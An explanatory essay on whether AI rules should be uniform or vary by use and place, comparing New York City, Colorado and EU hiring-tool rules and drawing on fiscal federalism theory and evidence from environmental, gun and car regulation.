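# Should AI Rules Vary by Use and Place, or Be Uniform?

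## What it means for AI rules to vary

Governments regulate artificial intelligence unevenly. New York City already has legal requirements for software that scores job applicants, and Colorado will have different ones from January 2027, while software that recommends films is subject to almost none in either place. Lawmakers, companies and advocacy groups disagree about whether such differences are a sensible response to different risks or an expensive source of confusion. A uniform rule sets the same requirements everywhere and for every use it covers. The requirements of a context-based rule depend on what people use the AI system for, and those of a place-based rule depend on where they use it.

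The debate is most active in the United States, where Congress has passed no general law on AI and the states have legislated first. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, counted at least nineteen states that had adopted comprehensive consumer privacy laws since 2018, most of which also regulate automated decisions about people. States then began to legislate on AI directly. President Donald Trump warned them not to in late 2025, but six months later they were increasingly doing so anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

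### Use and place are separate questions

The European Union's AI Act is a single law that sets different duties for different uses of AI. It sorts uses into risk tiers by how much harm they could do, and all uses in a tier face the same duties. Software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications counts as high-risk (Euronews, 2025), while a spam filter faces almost no duties. Companies in Lisbon and Helsinki have the same duties for the same use, although national authorities do much of the enforcement and may enforce the law differently.

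American robotaxi rules, by contrast, vary by state for a single use, carrying passengers in a car with no driver. California requires a company to hold state permits before it charges for driverless rides, and other states set their own conditions. A robotaxi's operating area (the roads, hours and weather in which it is designed or legally allowed to drive) can therefore end at a state border for purely legal reasons.

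AI rules can vary by use, by place, or by both. Colorado's new law varies by both, since it applies only to organisations doing business in Colorado and only to decisions in seven listed areas, including jobs, housing, lending and insurance. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful models. Those laws differ by place but not by use, because they apply to the developer whatever customers later do with the model. The EU roughly favours the opposite, a single text for a whole continent that sorts strictly by use. Whether rules should vary by use and whether they should vary by place are therefore separate questions.

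### One hiring tool in Denver, New York City and Munich

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applicants based on their applications, and employers in three cities use the scores to choose whom to interview.

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out the employer's duties under it. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year by comparing how often it selects, or how highly it scores, people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. No audit result obliges the employer to stop using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. In a December 2025 audit, the New York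 State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

In Denver, as of early December 2026, the employer faces only general law. For decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the employer to tell applicants about the tool beforehand. Within thirty days of rejecting someone, the employer must explain the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and the applicant may ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not require an audit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the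 start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the date.

In Munich the tool falls in the AI Act's high-risk tier, whose duties include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of uses. In the meantime, the Munich employer is still bound by the EU's data protection regulation, which, as Kohler describes, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

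The three places differ in what they regulate, not only in how strictly. New York's audit concerns groups, Colorado's explanation concerns one rejected person, and the European duties apply mostly to the vendor before it sells the product. The New York and Colorado rules don't conflict, so a vendor and its customers can comply with both by doing more work.

Rules from more than one place can apply to the same job application. New York's audit requirement depends on where the job is, and its notice requirement depends on where the candidate lives. Colorado's definition of a protected consumer includes any job applicant who is a Colorado resident. If a Denver resident applies for a desk job in Manhattan with a company that also does business in Colorado, New York's audit requirement applies but its notice requirement does not. On the face of the text, Colorado's notice and explanation requirements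 also apply.

### Layers, spillovers and overrides

Much of the debate depends on whether a rule applies to the model layer or the use layer. The model layer is the developer's design, training and testing of the underlying AI model. California, New York and Illinois regulate this layer by requiring safety frameworks from the largest developers. The use layer is what people and organisations do with a finished system, such as a Denver employer rejecting an applicant based on the system's score.

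A spillover is an effect, good or bad, that one place's rule has on people elsewhere. California requires developers to publicly post summaries of their training data, so a reader in Ohio benefits even without an Ohio law. But if a state let a developer release a model that was good at breaking into computers, most of the victims would live in other places.

Regulatory arbitrage is moving or relabelling an activity so that a weaker rule applies to it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, a fully remote job needs no bias audit if the employer has no office in the city, so an employer that closed its Manhattan office and kept hiring the same people remotely would no longer need the audit. Relabelling is harder. A vendor might call its ranking a summary to qualify for Colorado's exemption for tools that merely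 organise information for a human reader, but the exemption does not cover a ranking that materially influences the outcome.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. A federal law that cancelled California's training-data requirement would preempt it. A higher government's law can also set a floor, a minimum that lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. A federal requirement that employers tell applicants about scoring tools would be a floor if New York City could still require its audit, and a ceiling if it could not.

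### Options between one rule and full local choice

Full uniformity amounts to a floor and a ceiling at the same height. Full local choice has neither. Most serious proposals lie somewhere between.

A national ceiling comes closest to uniformity. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft of this kind that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A ceiling doesn't have to require much of companies. If Congress cancelled state AI laws without setting any requirements of its own, the law would be the same in every state because no state would have AI rules.

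A time-limited override is a ceiling that expires. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The expiry date gives Congress a reason to return to the subject, but it gives companies only three years of certainty.

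Under a single-state waiver, a national rule applies everywhere, but one state may seek permission to set a stricter one. This approach is modeled on the US Clean Air Act, which lets California apply to set its own car-emission standards and lets other states copy them. Manufacturers therefore face at most two standards, rather than as many as fifty if each state could set its own. For AI, Congress could let only California keep stricter testing requirements for developers.

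Under a shared standard with local permits, every place accepts the same test of whether a product is safe, but each decides whether, where and when to allow it. A robotaxi company, for example, would show once that its cars meet a national safety standard, then negotiate streets and hours with each city.

A national floor leaves states the most room to set their own rules. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for binding federal safety standards that states would have the right to exceed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills on the most advanced AI as of 4 December, none of which would override stronger state laws. One comes from Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-led the June draft with its three-year override of state laws.

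New York City's bias audit shows how much the choice matters. The table assumes in each case that the national rule covers hiring tools.

| Option | Could the city keep its yearly audit? |
|---|---|
| Full uniformity | Only if the single national rule includes one |
| National ceiling | No, if it goes beyond the national rule |
| Time-limited override | Not until the override expires |
| Waiver for one state | Only if New York State holds the waiver |
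| Shared standard, local permits | The city would accept a common audit method and decide which tools to admit |
| National floor | Yes, on top of the national minimum |
| Full local choice | Yes |

### The case for each side

People who favour variation argue that harm depends on use. A bad hiring score can deprive someone of a livelihood, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening, so a single rule for both would be either too strict for films or too weak to protect job applicants. Places also differ in their streets, their weather and what their voters will accept. Nobody yet knows which rules work, and states can try different ones. Kohler calls the states "regulators of first resort" and invokes their old role as laboratories of democracy. A failed experiment in one state can be easy to abandon. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one before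 it had taken effect. If Congress had enacted the same text, the whole country would have had to wait for Congress to change it.

One argument for a uniform rule is that a company can offer the same model in every state on the same day, so a lax state's choices affect people in strict states, and a developer can choose to base itself in the lax state. Differing rules also add legal work, even when they have the same aim. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of Colorado and California gives an example. If a trained recruiter reads a tool's ranking, weighs it against the other evidence and has authority to depart from it, the tool can still count as covered in Colorado but falls outside California's rules, which apply only to systems that substantially replace human judgment. Vendors have to pay for advice on such differences, and a small vendor pays about as much as a large one. In *Comments on the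 Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's draft rules diverge needlessly from comparable federal and state ones. On this view, state experiments should eventually end, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the state laws as trials that could supply a blueprint for a federal law to replace them.

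Some of this disagreement is about how strict the rules should be. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked the June draft for turning a floor into "a federal ceiling", but his organisation also wants binding national standards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the same draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but a net loss as written, because it preempted too much state law. Setting a good national rule and broadly overriding state laws are separate choices, even when one bill combines them.

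The arguments for uniformity are also stronger for the model layer than for the use layer. A model is the same in every state, while an unfair job rejection in Denver mostly hurts someone in Denver. The line between the layers is hard to draw, though, which complicates the case for federal rules on models and state rules on uses, the split the June draft proposed on paper. For example, Colorado's hiring rules require a tool's developer to tell employers what categories of data the tool was trained on. That duty is meant to help regulate the tool's use, but it applies to the developer, and a court might well read it as a rule about development.

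### Evidence that bears on the question

Economic theory can identify when tailored rules beat a single rule, which depends chiefly on how much places differ and how much harm crosses their borders, but it cannot measure either. In other regulated fields, researchers have compared neighbouring places that adopted different rules. These natural experiments measure real effects, though of rules about something other than AI. Regulators can also run deliberate trials, such as sandboxes, in which they supervise named firms and excuse them from some rules for a limited time. Utah has run one for AI under a 2024 law. A sandbox can show how a product behaves in one place, but the results may not apply elsewhere.

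Evidence from AI itself is thinner but more direct. The texts of state laws, unlike counts of bills filed, show how much rules differ. The EU's experience tests whether officials can sort uses into tiers that remain workable. Robotaxi permits show whether companies go where rules are lightest, and crash records can show whether the same vehicle is equally safe in different cities, which is important in deciding whether cities need different rules. Cost estimates bear on the business case for uniformity, but they are scarce, and many come from parties with a stake in the answer. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost businesses. Surveys bear on the democratic argument for local choice, which is weak if people in Texas and Massachusetts want much the same thing.

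## Economic theory: when tailored rules beat a single rule

Most of the relevant theory comes from fiscal federalism, the branch of economics that studies which level of government should do what. Economists developed it for public services such as parks, schools and police. Its central result is the decentralization theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates stated in 1972. As quoted in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization* (Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues), the theorem holds that if central provision saves no money and what one place provides does not affect others, welfare is "at least as high (and typically higher)" when each place gets the level of service that suits it than when all get the same one. Oates restated the argument in 1999 and again in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002), where he noted that it covers powers to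 regulate as well as powers to tax and spend. For AI rules, the strictness of a rule takes the place of the level of a service.

The theorem assumes that places differ and that each place's choice affects only its own residents. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, gave three reasons why places differ in American environmental law. People in different regions want different amounts of protection. The same standard also does more good in some regions, since a strict limit on air pollution helps more people in a dense city than elsewhere. Costs vary too, since some emission limits are cheaper to meet in warm weather. Robotaxi rules could differ between cities for all three reasons, because cities differ in snow, traffic and what voters will tolerate. Weather and streets don't affect how a chatbot should handle personal data, so the case for varying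 that rule by place rests almost entirely on what residents want.

### Two places with different ideal rules

Suppose two states of equal size each want a rule for hiring software, with strictness measured from 0 (no duties) to 10. The ideal rule is a 2 for the first state and a 6 for the second. The loss from a wrong rule is the square of its distance from the ideal, so missing by two points does four times the harm of missing by one.

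A single rule at 4 misses by two points in both states, for a loss of 4 + 4 = 8. No other single rule does better; at 5, for example, the loss is 9 + 1 = 10. If each state writes its own rule, the loss is zero. Variation is therefore worth 8, and it wins only if the added cost of complying with two rules, plus any harm that spills over the border, comes to less than 8. (This leaves out anything the states learn from each other's trials.)

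If the states' ideals are 3 and 5, a single rule at 4 produces a total loss of only 1 + 1 = 2. Because losses are squared distances, halving the gap between the states cuts the benefit of separate rules to a quarter. Modest differences of opinion therefore rarely justify separate rules, but large ones can, even when separate rules add considerable paperwork.

The loss also depends on how the population is divided. If nine-tenths of the people live in the first state and the total population stays the same, the best single rule drops to 2.4 and the loss to about 2.9. Nearly all of that loss falls on the small state, because the rule mostly reflects the large state's preferences.

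The same calculation applies when rules vary by use. Replace the two states with two products, a film recommender whose ideal rule is a 2 and a hiring tool whose ideal is a 6, and a single rule again produces a loss of 8. But the two kinds of variation have different drawbacks. A vendor that sells hiring tools nationally has to learn every state's rule if rules vary by place, but only the hiring rule if they vary by use. When rules vary by use, though, somebody has to decide which use each product belongs to, and sellers have a reason to argue for the category with lighter rules.

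Varying rules by use also doesn't require a separate rule for every product. Suppose four uses have ideal rules at 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the loss for each use is the squared gap between its actual and ideal rule. A single rule at 3.5 gives a total loss of 17. Two tiers, at 1.5 and 5.5, reduce it to 1, and four separate rules reduce it to zero. A few risk tiers can therefore capture most of the benefit of tailoring if uses fall into clusters and officials put each use in the right tier.

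### Spillovers and floors

Now suppose each state's rule also protects people in the other state, as a rule that makes a model harder to misuse for hacking would. Each state still chooses 2 or 6 because it considers only its own residents, but the best rules for the two states together are stricter. The table shows losses relative to those stricter rules.

| Joint best for the two states | Each state chooses | Best single rule | Best floor |
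|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 (no spillover) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 and 9 | 18 | 8 | 8 |

Local choice does better than a single rule when spillovers are small, but worse once they are large. The floor does at least as well as both in every row. When the jointly best levels are 3 and 7, for example, a floor of 3 raises the lax state to its best level and leaves the strict state at 6, one point short.

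Calsamiglia, Garcia-Milà and McGuire (2013) give another argument for floors in *Tobin Meets Oates*. In their model, people care whether everyone in the country has enough of a basic service, a preference they call solidarity. For a relevant range of such preferences, a common minimum that local governments could top up did better than every other system they analysed. The AI equivalent would be a Denver voter who is troubled that job applicants in other states can't ask a human to reconsider a rejection. Revesz accepts a version of this argument for a minimum level of health protection, which he compares to a constitutional guarantee. But he thinks American environmental law provides that minimum badly, because it limits one pollutant at a time and ignores a person's total exposure.

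More spillover between regions can strengthen the case for local choice, as Koethenbuerger (2007) shows in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*. In his model, two regions buy a public service, and a share of what each buys also benefits the other. In one of his illustrations, one region values the service at 2 and the other at 7. If demand responds strongly to these valuations (his formulas with an elasticity parameter of one half) and nothing yet spills over, the regions spend 4 and 49 when left alone, or 53 in total. A central government that must treat them equally spends 20.25 in each, or 40.5 in total. Once a little of the spending starts to benefit the neighbour, the advantage of local choice grows because it provides more spending to share.

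The exception arises only while local choice already gives better results than central choice. Once central choice does better, further spillover only increases its advantage. Koethenbuerger concluded that the theorem's practical advice still holds. The eager region in his model resembles California, with its requirement to publish training-data summaries. A national rule set at the average state's level of enthusiasm might produce less information in total.

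### Can a central government tailor its rules?

The sums above assume that a central government sets the same rule everywhere. If Congress could set a 2 for one state and a 6 for the other, and adjust each for its effects on the neighbouring state, the result would be better than any column in the table. Oates gave two reasons to doubt that Congress would do this. A central agency has trouble finding out what people in each locality want, and even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some areas more than others.

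In *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Breton thought the assumption of uniform national policy was little more than a definition. A national government doesn't have to clear snow in regions where none falls. Canada's federal government pursues different goals for its Atlantic and Pacific fisheries, and France lets its prefects, the officials who represent the state locally, adapt national policies to their areas.

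The objection is much stronger for AI rules that vary by use than for those that vary by place. Oates's political pressure comes from voters who resent getting less than people elsewhere, and rules that vary only by use are the same everywhere. The EU's AI Act already varies duties by use in a single law, and Congress could do the same. The theorem therefore supports letting rules differ by use, but it gives little reason to have states or cities set those rules unless the right rule for a use also differs between them.

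Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped the assumption that central provision must be uniform in a 2003 model that economists still use as a reference point. Their central legislature can give districts different amounts of a service, paid for from a common tax. The problems with central provision now come from politics. As Koethenbuerger describes this line of work, a bare majority of representatives can favour its own districts, or voters can elect representatives with different tastes from their own to influence what the legislature does. The conclusion is still nearly the same as Oates's. As Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) summarise it in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong.

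This model fits rules less well than it fits spending, because a rule on hiring software has no shared budget for districts to draw on. The closest parallel is a vote that imposes costs on other legislators' constituents. Legislators from states without AI companies could support duties whose costs fall mostly on California firms, and legislators from states with many AI companies could trade votes to weaken duties that protect people elsewhere.

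A common minimum can also do harm when it is set by vote. *An Equilibrium Model of Federal Mandates* (Crémer and Palfrey, 2002) models a federation that first votes on a common minimum and then lets each district vote on its own level. Voters in strict districts lose nothing from a minimum that binds only other districts, and they gain from the spillovers. Voters in lax districts who wanted a higher level than their neighbours also gain. When spillovers are small, the majority therefore sets the minimum too high, and the federation ends up worse off than with no minimum. The losses fall on people in lax districts who wanted a low level.

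The second row of the table shows how this could happen. If the strict state's voters set the floor at 6, their own preferred level, the loss would be 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 2 under local choice. Crémer and Palfrey also found that strict districts may relax their own standards once their neighbours do more. In an example with three districts of three voters each, every possible minimum lost a majority vote to some alternative, so the result could depend on which proposals came to a vote. A national floor for AI is therefore safest where harm clearly crosses state lines, because elsewhere a majority of states can outvote the others on a matter that affects only those others.

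### Competition between places

Places also compete for companies. The legal scholar Swire describes the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which states lower their standards below the level that would be best for them to attract industry. Suppose two states each rate the outcome 3 if both keep strict rules and 2 if both relax them. If only one relaxes, it gains employers and rates the outcome 4, while the other loses them and rates it 1. Each state does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both relax and end up at 2, although both would prefer 3. A common minimum standard would solve this problem, which neither state could solve alone.

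Revesz rejected this as a general argument for federal rules. He argued that a state that admits a factory is selling the right to locate there, and competition among sellers is usually good for everyone. He relied on a model by Oates and the economist Robert Schwab in which states compete for investment with taxes and environmental standards. Each state's residents gain wages but lose clean air when firms arrive. In the model, each state taxes firms exactly the cost of the services they use, and tightens its standard until the value of slightly cleaner air equals the wages lost. The result is best for the country, with no federal involvement.

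Revesz accepted that the model's assumptions sometimes fail, but he argued that this can make rules too strict as well as too lax. A company with market power can extract lax rules from a state. A state that companies badly want to enter can impose overly strict ones, and the right federal remedy would then be a ceiling. He added that a federal floor in one field may only move the competition to another. States that can no longer offer lax pollution rules can offer lax rules on something else, or lower taxes.

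In *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation*, a later paper on tax competition, Brueckner (2004) simulated communities that tax mobile businesses to pay for services their residents value differently. Local choice did better than a single policy when tastes differed widely and investment was slow to leave. When investment left easily, the harm from competition outweighed the benefit of local choice, even if tastes differed widely. Oates, reviewing the evidence in 2002, thought the losses from competition were probably small. He cited a simulation by Ian Parry in which they were mostly around 3 percent of the revenue raised, and studies that found no decline in environmental protection after Washington gave states more responsibility in the 1980s.

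How far this applies to AI depends on what triggers the rule. Colorado's hiring law protects Colorado applicants wherever the vendor is based, so a vendor can't avoid it by moving its office to Texas. A rule that applied only to developers in Colorado would be much easier to avoid. The Oates and Schwab model also assumes that the people who get the jobs bear the harm. But if a state hosted a careless AI developer, its residents would earn the wages while people in other states bore most of the harm.

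That is a spillover problem, which Revesz distinguished from the race to the bottom because the remedies differ. He considered spillovers a compelling reason for federal action when states can't easily bargain with each other, but only for action aimed at the spillover itself. His example of a failure was the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set federal limits on the concentration of pollutants in each area's air. A state could meet the limits by encouraging factories to build taller chimneys, which sent the pollution to its neighbours. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A national AI rule could fail similarly if it measured something that developers could improve without reducing the harm to people in other states.

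### When one market's rule becomes everyone's

Competition can also make rules stricter. The introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that builds on the political scientist David Vogel's book *Trading Up*, says that virtually all scholars who have examined the race to the bottom challenge it. Vogel went further and argued for a "California effect", in which a large market's strict rules spread to places that never adopted them.

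Suppose a company has 100 customers, 40 of them in a strict state, and meeting that state's rule costs an extra $1 per customer. Building everything to the strict rule costs $100. Keeping a second version for the other states cuts the compliance cost to $40 but adds the cost of running two versions. If that added cost is $30, the company keeps two versions. If it is $80, the company sells the strict version everywhere, including to the 60 customers whose states did not adopt the rule.

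The strict state also has to be large enough that the company won't leave. Where two versions are impractical, staying costs $100, so the company needs a profit of more than $2.50 on each of its 40 customers in the state. With only 10 customers there, it would need more than $10 each.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the EU's version of this influence the "Brussels effect." In her account, a jurisdiction's rules spread abroad this way only if it has a large market, regulators with the expertise and powers to enforce, and a willingness to choose strict rules. The rules must also govern something that can't easily move away, typically sales to consumers, and companies must find it too costly or difficult to offer different versions in different markets.

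The last condition separates the model layer from the use layer. A vendor can show Colorado's notice only to Colorado applicants, but a developer can't cheaply train one model for California and another for Nevada. A state rule that changed how developers train their models could therefore become a national rule in practice. States may have less choice at the model layer than they appear to have, because the strictest large state would set the rule for everyone.

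Whether that is good depends on spillovers. With no spillover and ideals of 2 and 6, a product built to 6 everywhere gives the lax state a loss of 16, twice the total loss from a compromise at 4. This is a serious argument for a national ceiling, since a floor would not prevent that loss. If protection spills over strongly, as in the last row of the table, building to 6 everywhere produces a total loss of 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 18 if each state got a product built to its own rule, and the lax state's residents are better off because of California's rule.

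Revesz drew a related distinction between product rules and process rules. Differing rules for a product, such as a car or a pesticide, break up the national market and lose the savings of large-scale production, so he thought a combined floor and ceiling could make sense for products. Differing rules for how a factory operates don't stop it from selling its goods everywhere. For AI, a limit on what a model will do resembles a product rule, while an employer's duty to explain a rejection is closer to a process rule.

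He also suggested dividing the work of regulation. Fifty states have little reason to study separately how dangerous a pollutant is, but their preferences matter in deciding how much risk to accept. Under the same division, one national body could test AI models and each state could decide which uses to permit.

### Subsidies for places

Economists have a parallel debate about whether subsidies should vary by place. Place-based policies direct money to particular areas, but many economists have preferred to help poor people directly, wherever they live. In 2018, Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers made a prominent case for place-based policies. They found that a rise in demand for labour increases employment more in areas where many people have long been out of work, so the same hiring subsidy could create more jobs in the struggling parts of the eastern American heartland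 than in a prosperous city.

Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti studied a much older example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that built dams and roads in a poor southern region from the 1930s. They estimated that its investments raised national manufacturing productivity enough to cover the programme's cost. Factories also clustered in the region and made each other more productive, but losses elsewhere in the country cancelled that gain.

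The same measure can work differently in different places, and this is true of rules too, though less often than it might seem. A bias audit does more good in a city where most large employers score applicants with software than in a county where hardly any do. But the audit also costs little in that county, because few employers have to buy one. A subsidy costs money wherever officials send it, whereas a rule on using a product imposes costs mainly where people use the product. A technology being more common in some places is therefore a weak reason for place-based rules. A better reason is that it performs differently from place to place, as a robotaxi might where it snows.

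The main objection to place-based policy is that places are crude proxies for people. Oates pointed out that when governments transfer money from rich areas to poor ones, some of it goes from poor households in the rich areas to rich households in the poor ones. Place-based rules have the same weakness. In the earlier two-state example, the ideals of 2 and 6 could be averages, with residents wanting 0 and 4 in the first state and 4 and 8 in the second. A single rule at 4 then gives a total loss of 16 + 0 + 0 + 16 = 32. Separate state rules reduce this only to 16, because they still miss every resident's ideal by two points. Breton doubted that people in small places are reliably more alike than people in large ones, though he offered only casual evidence.

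People and companies also move. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that this helps local choice, since people will settle where the policies suit them and each place's residents will become more alike. The evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite one study that found American communities becoming more similar to one another over time, the opposite of what sorting predicts, and another that found incomes varied less within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts to choose from. When many people move to a subsidised area, rents also rise and much of the subsidy ends up with landowners. Neither effect matters much for AI rules, because few people would change states for a better explanation of a job rejection, and the rules are unlikely to have much effect on rents.

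The concern about local capture applies more fully to AI. In *Political Centralization and Government Accountability*, Boffa, Piolatto and Ponzetto modelled voters who differ in how well they can monitor self-serving politicians. Informed voters reduce the abuse, but each additional one reduces it by less. If 20 percent of voters are informed in one region and 80 percent in another, separate governments hurt the first region more than they help the second, compared with a single government answering to both. Uneven information therefore favours centralisation. A small state with few reporters or officials who understand AI could easily end up with a law drafted by its largest technology employer.

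Revesz doubted that Washington does better than the states. A concentrated industry can outweigh millions of citizens who each have little at stake, in Congress as well as in a state capital, and established companies sometimes want regulation because it keeps out competitors. A national AI rule that only the largest developers could afford to follow would be an example, and they would have to win it only once rather than in each state.

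Varying rules by place creates a burden that varying subsidies does not. A hiring subsidy in West Virginia requires nothing of a company in Oregon, so fifty subsidy programmes can run side by side. But if fifty states set different rules for the same hiring tool, a vendor that sells nationally has to learn all of them. The benefits of place-based rules therefore have to outweigh this burden, which depends on how much the rules really differ and how cheaply a company can satisfy several at once.

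## Other regulated fields: what happened when neighbouring rules differed

Theory can't establish how much harm crosses borders or how easily companies move, but economists have measured both in fields where rules have differed by place for decades. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) describes the ideal test, in which a government assigns strict rules to factories at random, so that any later gap between factories under strict and lax rules could come only from the rules. Governments don't do this, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to companies' prospects, such as the wind or a fixed calendar, determines which of two similar companies faces the tougher rule.

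There is no comparable evidence for AI yet. Colorado's hiring law has not taken effect, New York City has barely enforced its own, and no census lists which employers use which tools. In older fields, governments kept the records that researchers needed: how many people each factory employed, where a shop first sold a gun that police later recovered, and what rating each examiner gave each bank.

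### Factories in counties with dirty air

After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the federal Environmental Protection Agency set national limits on four pollutants. Each year it classifies every county as meeting or exceeding the limit for each pollutant. In a county over the limit, a plant that emits the pollutant and makes a large investment must install state-of-the-art equipment and accept a ceiling on its emissions. Since 1977 it has also had to offset any increase in emissions with a cut elsewhere in the county. In a county under the limit, large investments need only cheaper equipment, and existing plants face almost no rules. The rules are place-based because a factory's duties under the same federal law depend on its location.

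Greenstone matched these classifications to 1.75 million plant records from five national censuses of manufacturing between 1967 and 1987. Pittsburgh's county, for example, was over all four limits when the recession of 1980–82 hit and its factories cut back. Simply comparing it with a cleaner county would have attributed the recession's effects to the air rules. But the strict rules covered only plants that emitted the pollutant in question, so Greenstone could compare them with other factories in the same county, which went through the same recession without those rules. Counties' classifications also changed over time, so he could compare the same plant with and without the strict rules. Weather affected some classifications too, because winds from the Ohio Valley carried ozone into the Northeast and helped push counties with little ozone of their own over the limit.

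Greenstone estimated that the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others between 1972 and 1987, equal to 3.4 percent of all manufacturing employment. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 118,000 to 1,065,000 jobs. He also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but the intervals for those estimates include zero.

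The main weakness of Greenstone's estimate is double counting. If a plant with 100 jobs moves from a strict county to a lax one, the strict county loses 100 and the lax one gains 100, so the gap between them grows by 200 although the country has lost no jobs. Greenstone acknowledged that the estimate could therefore overstate the strict counties' losses by up to a factor of two. He doubted that relocation explained all of the change, because a lax county might soon become strict and because a steel or paper mill is expensive to abandon.

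The headline number also depends on comparing each plant with itself over time. With that comparison, strict status is estimated to have cut five-year job growth at carbon monoxide emitters by 16 percentage points. Without it, the estimate is 9 points for those plants and about 1 point for ozone emitters, which account for most of the lost jobs. Applied to the same employment figures, the smaller estimates imply a loss of around 200,000 jobs, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

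Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, used data from 1963 to 1992 to study where companies opened new plants. Strict rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Because the rules were tougher on large plants, industries shifted towards small single-plant firms that regulators watched less closely, and older plants kept their exemptions. Becker and Henderson concluded that both responses added to pollution. Companies could therefore face weaker rules by locating elsewhere or by staying small.

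Movement of this kind isn't necessarily a failure. In an earlier draft, Becker and Henderson found polluting activity shifting to cleaner, less populated areas, where each ton of pollution harms fewer people. Revesz gives a similar reason for tailoring air rules. The shift counts as the rule working if the receiving counties would have accepted the factories even if they had borne all the effects themselves, and as regulatory arbitrage if they would not.

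### Guns traced across state lines

Guns move between states more easily than factories do. *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2013) used data linking guns recovered by police to the states they came from. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and the flow was heavier between nearby states. Criminals were also more likely to have guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws. A strict state therefore gets less protection from its own law than it would if its neighbours had the same one.

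Illegal guns move more between US states that are close together. *Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) puts transfers between adjacent states at about 2.5 times the level between otherwise similar states that don't share a border, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.3. Each additional 1,000 kilometres cuts transfers by about 65 percent.

This evidence is weaker than Greenstone's in one important way, because no outside factor like the wind determined which states had weak gun laws. States that regulate guns lightly also tend to have more gun owners, so some of the flow may reflect plentiful supply rather than the law. Police also don't trace every gun they find. And we can't tell from the traces how far gun crime would fall if one state tightened its law, because some buyers would turn to another state with weak laws. But the traces do establish that the spillover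 exists and runs in the direction theory predicts.

### How a national average undoes a state's rule

Harm can also shift to another place without a buyer carrying it there. In the late 2000s fourteen US states, led by California, planned to limit greenhouse gas emissions per mile from new cars. California needed a federal waiver to do this. A federal fuel-economy standard already applied to each carmaker's average across all the cars it sold in the country, with a separate average for light trucks. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) explained how the two rules would interact.

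Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars a year, 40 in the strict states and 60 elsewhere. The federal standard allows an average of 4 gallons per 100 miles, and the carmaker only just meets it. If each car drives 100 miles, the fleet burns 400 gallons.

The strict states now set a limit of 3.4 gallons, so the 40 cars sold there burn 136 gallons instead of 160. But the federal standard still allows 400 gallons for the whole fleet, which leaves 264 for the other 60 cars, or 4.4 gallons each. Many customers elsewhere want bigger cars, and the carmaker had been limiting sales of those only to meet the federal average. It can now cut their prices, or leave out fuel-saving parts, until the fleet is back at 400 gallons. Cars in the strict states burn less fuel, cars elsewhere burn more, and the national total is unchanged.

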